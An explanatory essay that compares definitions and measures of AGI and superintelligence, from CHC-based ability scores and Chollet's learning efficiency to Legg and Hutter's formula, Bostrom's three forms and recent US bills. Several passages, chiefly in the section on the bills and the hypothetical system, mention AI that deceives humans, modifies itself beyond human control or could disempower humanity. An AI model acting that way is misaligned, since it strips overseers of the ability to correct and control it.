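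| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of smaller ones with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for adaptation. In a test of adaptation, someone might have to sort cards by an unstated rule, guided only by "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, understanding other people's beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of seven.

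GPT-5's results show a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. A person with that combination would be very unusual. Many of the tasks behind the low marks are simple for people, such as remembering the gist of a story or noticing that something is missing from a picture. The main advantage of testing abilities separately is that it reveals such weaknesses, whereas a system might do well on a large mixed task by using a strength to work around a weakness.

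The definition lists abilities with example tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore can't easily train on the answers, but two testers could score the same system differently.

A system could score 100% and still be unable to do most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they leave out professional know-how and physical skills. A system could therefore be AGI by their definition but not by OpenAI's. Aguilera Briones considers it a strength that they fixed the ten abilities in advance, because developers can't then pick only the areas where their systems do well. But Aguilera Briones also finds that they leave out the ability to act autonomously, where Aguirre's definition is strongest, and don't make clear whether performing well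 when prompted is enough.

The scores of 27% and 57% are now out of date, but in August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the same results. Newer systems would probably do better, but only in some rows. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so even a system that made major mathematical discoveries could not score higher there.

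### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take the *arithmetic mean* of the ten ability scores. GPT-5's percentages add up to 570, and dividing by ten gives 57%. This method treats strengths as making up for weaknesses point for point, so ten more points in music would raise the score as much as ten more points in memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that some abilities depend on others. People use working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, so a severe weakness in either limits everything else, and being excellent at mathematics doesn't make up for it. One alternative is the *geometric mean*, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It treats every ability as indispensable, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its overall score zero.

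Both are special cases of the formula

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily still. Fourati does not choose a single value. The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, and for GPT-5 it comes to 24%. (Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%. With the 57% profile, the result is about 23%.) A zero in any ability forces M(p) to zero whenever p is zero or less, so nearly all of GPT-5's 24% comes from the more forgiving half of the range.

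These methods are easier to judge when tried on other cases, so the table adds a hypothetical GPT-5 whose memory storage score has improved from 0 to 30% (a case Fourati also considers) and a person who cannot form new memories but has full marks for everything else.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | Person who forms no new memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | 90% |
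| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 23–24% | 54% | 38% |

None of the three measures seems right in every column. People with profound amnesia can have a normal IQ, so it would be perverse to rate their intelligence at zero. But they often can't live independently, so 90% overstates what they can do. The coherence-based measure is a compromise between the other two, but how close it is to each depends on the range from −1 to 1, which Fourati chose because stricter values give almost every uneven system a score near zero.

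The geometric mean is also very unstable near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 39%. No memory test is accurate enough to justify such a difference. Fourati's table shows 16% for GPT-5 because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. The coherence-based measure has a milder form of the same problem, since an improvement in one ability out of ten can more than double it.

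Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to the results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of human abilities are not in the same units, and two numbers can be close by accident.

Fourati also argues that averaging within each ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, can hide further zeros. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for recognising speech with zero for rhythm and musical judgment, and a geometric mean would reduce it to almost zero. Any total therefore depends on how finely one divides the abilities as well as on how one combines them. These choices do not affect when a system reaches AGI, because a system with 100% in all ten abilities scores 100% by every method. They affect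 only how far away a system appears to be before then, and the ten separate scores are more useful for judging that distance than any total.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

The cognitive framework from Google DeepMind, by Burnell and colleagues, scores ten faculties of its own separately and does not combine the scores. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

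Burnell and colleagues' list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but gives much more prominence to attention, metacognition and social cognition. It also leaves out speed, which counts for 10% of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, because speed depends partly on computer hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure speed alongside each faculty.

They propose to test a system in three stages. Testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, ideally ones that the developers have kept private so that no system can have trained on them. A third party audits both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms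 on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests for lacking good comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, the percentage of correct answers can mislead. If almost everyone in a sample of people recognises at least 95 of 100 everyday objects, a system that recognises 90 has a high score but does worse than nearly all of them. If most people can solve only 20 of 100 difficult logic problems, a system that solves 50 may do better than nearly all of them.

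Burnell and colleagues don't say which percentile a system must reach to count as AGI. They say only that a system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. Half of the sample is above the median on any given faculty, but far fewer people are above it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger, but a system above the median on all ten would still be more evenly capable than most people. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then, because a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

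So far this is a plan. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind was offering $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five faculties. Even with enough tests, researchers will have to show that each one isolates the faculty it is supposed to measure, a problem known as construct validity.

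### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on CHC theory as the best-supported account of human intelligence. But the evidence for the theory comes from differences between people, which limits how much it can show about machines. Factor analysis only detects abilities that vary. Almost every adult knows that a cup covered with a newspaper is still there. Since adults would all score the same on this ability, it would leave no trace in the statistics, and a list of abilities based on those statistics could omit something that a machine lacked.

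Another difficulty is that a machine's performance in one area is an unsafe guide to its performance in others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn quite a lot from a short test. But GPT-5 combines perfect mathematics with no memory storage, and someone who had tested only its mathematics and writing would have formed a very wrong idea of its other abilities.

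*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who looked for factors directly in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found a general factor, as in people. CHC theory separates knowledge from reading and writing, but in the models' scores these merged into one factor. Neither result reveals much about how the models work. Many of the 591 were distinct only in name, and larger models trained on more text tend to improve at everything, which would produce a general factor regardless of how they worked internally. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes that a factor loading (the strength of the link between a test and a factor) records an association, "not an internal mechanism".

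Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists even in people. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these can work against each other. Young children learn fast because their minds are changing quickly, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, a machine that is strong in some abilities and weak in others has not fallen short of general intelligence, because no such single ability exists.

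Human abilities are still the obvious things to test if the question is whether a machine can match people, even if those abilities form different groups in the machine. But the list is then a checklist, and CHC theory can't justify its details. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. That decision is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theory. Neither does their decision to give speed as much weight as reasoning.

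Burnell and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they point out that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division reflects how the human brain works. They focus instead on how well a system keeps track of information over time.

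This makes a practical difference to the zero in GPT-5's profile. Suppose a developer adds software that saves notes after every conversation and looks them up later. The model is unchanged, but the whole system can now recall a customer's preferences from last month. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system and give it credit for remembering. Someone who wanted to know whether the model had a human-like ability to store memories might not give it that credit. One way to choose between these views is to check which kind of score better predicts the jobs a system can do. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have not yet established how weaknesses in each faculty affect performance on real work.

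## Should intelligence be defined by how well a system learns?

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can already do. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system a skill without giving it any ability to learn new ones. They would define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for.

In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine would need planning, memory and learning to play chess well, because people do. As Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Deep Blue became the best player in the world without most of these abilities, and researchers learned very little about human thought from it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things. We can't infer the same about a machine whose engineers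 did the learning. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence, except the skill of learning a broad range of tasks.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any possible machine. Their 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*, starts from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that acts, and an *environment* is whatever it interacts with, such as a game or a simulated world. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward (a number indicating how well it is doing) from the environment and responds with an action.

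In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody explains the rules, so the agent has to work them out from its observations and rewards.

The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

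where Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment μ, which is any environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long string of random digits has high complexity.

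The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. Weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test.

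A toy case with three environments shows how the calculation works. One agent is a chess program, and the other is a general learner that remembers its recent actions and repeats whatever has paid off. (The numbers are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | General learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for pressing the left button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
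| Pays for alternating between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/8 × 0.1) + (1/64 × 1.0) = 0.053. The general learner scores (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/64 × 0.1) = 0.327, about six times as much. Even if the learner became perfect at chess, its score would rise by only 0.014. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that merely keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

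The formula measures performance rather than learning. But an agent is scored across every computable environment and isn't told in advance which one it is in, so it can only do well overall by learning. Rewards it misses while learning lower its score, which favours fast learners.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described a hypothetical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on this formula. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. It then calculates the future reward from each possible course of action, averaged over all the hypotheses, and takes the first step of the course with the highest average. In the coin game, a long run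 of double heads would make biased coins more probable, and AIXI would switch to guessing two.

Hutter proved that no other agent has a higher weighted average reward across environments than AIXI, but other agents can do better in particular environments. A chess program, for example, would beat AIXI in their first game, because AIXI would still be learning the rules. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, add that AIXI is a method of learning. The fair comparison is therefore with the method that produces a chatbot, not the finished chatbot, unless AIXI first receives the same training data.

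### Can anyone use the formula?

Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing whether each shorter program ever finishes running, and no general method can determine this.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A tester could still approximate the intelligence score by generating many random programs, using them as environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Watts-Per-Intelligence*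 (2025) instead uses a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, as the toy case does. That makes the score computable, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which is what Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

The more serious objection is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in technical terms, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Changing the language changes K by a limited number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. That change hardly matters for many purposes, but here K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

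Suppose the toy case used a language with chess built in, so that chess had a complexity of 1 and the two button games had complexities of 5 and 6. The chess program would then score 0.505 and the general learner 0.091, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum if its designer builds it around a different reference machine from the one used for scoring.

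One of their constructions assigns a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys an arbitrary set of rules, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks one. As long as obedience brings a reasonable reward, AIXI never breaks a rule, so it never discovers that the punishment isn't real. If the rules made it predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, it would keep doing so, even though tossing a coin would get about half the digits right.

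In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, though they admitted they had no elegant way to choose one. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Another remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mentions, is to make AIXI explore more. This could help AIXI overcome a bad starting assumption, but it doesn't settle which weights to use when scoring the agent.

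Giving simple environments the most weight is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. People mostly want help with things like medicine and law, which are not especially simple. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They respond that any restriction to relevant worlds also needs strong assumptions. That is true, but the choice of reference machine is an assumption too, and it seems better to choose the relevant tasks openly.

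### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. He argues that skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data.

Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions. A developer could record the best move for each one, and a program that looked up these moves would never lose. On a four-by-four board, the same program would have no recorded moves to look up. A child who had played a dozen games might still lose sometimes but could adapt to the larger board in minutes.

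Larger games have too many positions to list, but Chollet describes a program that finds the most similar position in its table and copies the response. With unlimited examples, such a program could master any video game. Its ability to generalise would not improve, because more examples fill the gaps between known positions but don't help with anything very different from them.

OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this in practice. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet thought in 2019 that the neural networks of the time worked much like the look-up program. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says newer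 reasoning systems have at least some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. The full formula also weights tasks by how valuable they are and averages over the whole range. Chollet defines the terms using the shortest program that does the task well enough, called the solution:

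- **Priors** are the share of the solution already present in the system when it starts.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, but it counts for a slow learner that still needs it.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that is missing both from the initial system and from the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that simplest program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

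Here are three imaginary systems that all reach the same skill at the same task.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only watched them perform the task could not tell them apart.

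Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of a universal scale. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly solve spatial puzzles in four dimensions. So human intelligence is specialised, like the human body, although both adapt to far more than they evolved for. Chollet would compare machines with people only on tasks that people can learn, and only where both start with similar knowledge. As that shared starting point, he proposes the basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that psychologists think people are born with. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to build such a test.

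This formula has practical problems too. It relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. That is especially difficult for a language model trained on much of the internet. Only information relevant to the task counts, so a large training set doesn't lower the score by itself, but a tester would have to know how much of the solution the training data contained.

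Some critics doubt, even in principle, that intelligence can be defined as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Aguilera Briones warns that a test based on one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Legg and Hutter discuss the harder case of a young child, who may learn faster than an adult but can do much less. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people tend to call a child gifted for learning quickly, not for knowing a lot. Still, few people would rely on a child for work that requires expertise, such as giving legal advice.

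### Limited resources and the artificial scientist

AI researcher Pei Wang proposed in 1995 that intelligence is the ability to adapt with "insufficient knowledge and resources". By this standard, AIXI would not be intelligent, since it has unlimited computing power and never has to decide what to ignore.

Legg and Hutter, who quote Wang's definition, think its reference to resources is either unnecessary or wrong. They argue that there is no need to mention limits if every system must have them, and that if some system could avoid them, it would be odd to call an immensely capable machine unintelligent because it had plenty of computing power. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good reason not to rank systems by efficiency alone. But every real system has limited time and memory, and people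 admire a clever person largely for knowing which possibilities to skip. Chollet's main formula counts only information, though he suggests that others could also include computing, time, energy or risk.

Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of AGI research, also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". The comparison is useful because a scientist has to choose what to investigate and learn from a few expensive experiments, when no one can supply the answers in advance. To use it as a measure, however, researchers would have to agree on which scientist to compare the machine with, and in which field.

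### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the term AGI. The paper, whose co-authors include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, defines *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It proposes measuring this ability by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

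Goldfeder and colleagues object to "general" because they think people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, and ordinary software beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since one is about what is possible in principle and the other is about what is possible in practice. But people who call human intelligence general rarely mean that it extends to every computable problem, so the brain's limits seem a weak reason to abandon the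 word.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against building one system to do everything. They expect that, when resources are limited, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will do each task worse than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. Their proposal therefore allows for many different systems, each adapting to its own tasks.

Speed of learning is a less clear measure than they suggest when they contrast it with an endless list of performance tests. They don't give a unit, say how fast is fast enough, or specify which tasks are useful. A tester would still have to choose some tasks, and those tasks would stop being new once developers had seen them. Speed also depends on what a system knew beforehand. A program that had already practised a hundred card games would pick up another one quickly. Unlike a simple measure of speed, Chollet's formula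 would correct for that advantage.

### Does it matter how a system got its skills?

A hospital that buys software to find tumours in X-rays wants to know how many it finds and how many it misses, and has little reason to care whether the software learned from a thousand X-rays or a hundred million. Legg and Hutter take this view of intelligence in general, and say that what matters is "how well something works". They would call even an impossibly large look-up table intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments. Chollet's formula would give a score of zero to a program with all those answers built in.

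The disagreement is smaller when the task is fixed. Chollet agrees that performance is the right measure if the buyer wants only that task done, as specified. He is concerned with situations the developer didn't foresee and tasks for which nobody can buy enough data. In 2019 he cited evidence that 30 million examples of driving situations were too few to teach a neural network to drive by imitation alone.

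Learning can also matter to a user who cares only about results. Suppose one system can do 95 of a company's 100 tasks but can't learn new ones, while another can do 60 and learns one more every day. The first is more useful today, but the second will overtake it in 36 days and will keep up if the company's work changes. A manager would want to know what each system can do now and how quickly it learns. Someone worried about whether a system can already help to build a weapon would need to know only its current abilities, and it wouldn't matter if the system had memorised every step.

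## What would count as superintelligence?

Most definitions of AGI require a machine to do about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to do much better, but writers disagree about whether it must beat individuals or whole organisations, and on how many kinds of task. One American bill uses the term "artificial superintelligence" for machines that only match people. All these definitions are hard to apply because the usual tests compare a system with humans and stop working once the system has surpassed them.

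### Bostrom's three forms

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that is far better than humans at thinking in virtually every field humans care about. The definition doesn't mention machines, so a genetically altered person or a very well-organised society could qualify in principle. It also leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence.

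A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. An example would be a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. It would still have to wait for the outside world, so a chemical reaction that takes a week would feel to it like about 190 years.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of this. The collective form works best on problems that divide into parts, such as inspecting a thousand bridges. It helps less with work like writing a good novel, which a thousand novelists couldn't finish in a thousandth of the usual time.

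A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This is the hardest form to imagine, and Bostrom explained it by comparing people with other animals. Presumably no number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would come up with a theory of gravity.

Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence (speed, collective or quality) could eventually build the other two. They would still need different tests. Researchers can measure speed with a stopwatch and compare a collective with existing organisations, but they have no example of a mind of higher quality than a human's to compare a quality superintelligence with.

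### Google DeepMind's higher bar

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, following Legg and Hutter's measure, so they don't look for an exact threshold. They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They compare ASI with groups partly because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with a single person would raise the question of whether the copies were one system or many.

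One illustration of the scale of artificial superintelligence (ASI) compares it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. The group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, and with 20,000 members it would put in 200,000 person-years of work. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a year or less.

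Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology because human ability depends on tools. If the experts could use the latest technology, the standard would rise every year. In the extreme case, they could build an ASI and give it the problem, and then no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues believe that a group starting with 2010 technology couldn't build an ASI within ten years. That seems likely but not certain. AI researchers went from 2010 methods to GPT-3 in a decade, although they had much better chips by the end.

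Nobody can carry out this comparison, since living experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues consider another test, in which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Chess is a small-scale example. In the years after Deep Blue, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but today a person adds very little to the best engines.

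This "human obsolescence" test is easier to try out, but it may be much harder for a system to pass, because people who use AI themselves might still contribute long after the system has overtaken unaided experts. Genewein and colleagues prefer their first definition. They also worry that the name would mislead, since people would still have to decide which results were useful to them. If the tasks are too easy, the system also gets full marks with or without human help, which makes people look obsolete when they aren't.

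### Individuals or groups?

At the highest of Morris and colleagues' levels, a general system outperforms every individual human. This is a much lower standard than Genewein and colleagues'. Large companies regularly design and build airliners, which no single person could do.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre uses the higher standard, under which a superintelligence must outperform "collective human expertise", whether in quality, speed, generality or something else. Aguirre's minimum example is many AGIs that are each more capable than the best human expert, coordinate well and run at 100 times human speed. Because Aguirre's "full AGI" must already match top experts at nearly everything, Morris and colleagues could classify a slightly better system as ASI while Aguirre would still call it AGI.

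The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, didn't have to settle which. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill on data centres the following March, though a criminal law needs a clearer threshold than an open letter does.

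### Definitions in American bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a bill that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad goals.
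- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

A system can meet the second point by only matching people. Another Senate bill, S.2604, defines *AGI* as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. The two bills use nearly the same standard of ability for different terms. Hawley and Blumenthal's other two characteristics are about independence and danger, and a system could have both without being smarter than people.

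The loose wording matters less than it might, because no company's duties depend on it. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The testers would then advise Congress on whether such systems could become superintelligent and what to do about it, with nationalisation as one option.

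The bill has not become law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* in mid-September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote. The House speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish violations of its bans with up to 20 years in prison, so a lot depends on how it defines superintelligence. The definition changed within three weeks. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could match or exceed humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which might have included a chatbot as good as an ordinary person at a few dozen different things. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, the definition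 covered AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new wording still doesn't specify whether "humans" means average people, experts or organisations.

Both versions also count a system as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this criterion while being worse than people at most things, if it were good enough at the few skills needed. This is sensible for a law about preventing disasters, but it makes "superintelligence" partly a word for dangerous AI.

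The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Regulators could test for each of these separately without defining superintelligence. But the deception criterion is very broad, because any machine that won Turing's imitation game would meet it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill poor odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

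President Donald Trump uses the word as a new name for AI in general. In September 2026, he told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The term would then cover narrow systems such as spam filters.

### One system under seven definitions

Consider a hypothetical system that beats the best person in the world at 80% of the cognitive tasks on an agreed list. It is average or worse at the rest, which include negotiating face to face and learning a craft over several months. It can work alone for weeks and rewrite its own software in ways its owner might not be able to control. Large research institutes still outperform it on big projects, and it could not overthrow a government.

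| Definition | Whom must it beat? | At how many tasks? | Is the system an ASI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all | No |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | Most | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Virtually all | No |
| Keep the Future Human | Humanity's collective expertise | All domains | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans, by a wide margin | Essentially all | No |
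| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Humans, but matching them is enough | Most | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 23 wording | Humans | Most | Yes |

Small changes to the system would change which definitions it meets. If it beat the best individuals by a wide margin at 99% of tasks, it would meet Bostrom's definition and probably the Statement's, but still not Genewein and colleagues' or Aguirre's, because research institutes could outdo it. If it only equalled a typical professional at 80% of tasks, it would fall below Morris and colleagues' top level but still meet Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. Sanders and Casar's ban might cover it, depending on whether "human" performance means a professional's or an average person's.

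### Superhuman skill in one domain, or in many

Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold from superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain. Breadth matters because people hope or fear that superintelligence might speed up all of science, design its own successors or escape control, and each of these takes many different skills. Speeding up science, for example, includes deciding which disease to study and persuading a hospital to run a trial, which AlphaFold can't do.

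A collection of narrow systems is harder to classify. Suppose a company put a thousand programs behind one menu, each superhuman at its own task. Someone would still have to break a new problem into parts, choose the programs and notice when none fitted. If the company added software that did all this better than people, there would be little reason not to call the whole collection general. Bostrom's collective form explicitly allows for a superintelligence made of smaller parts.

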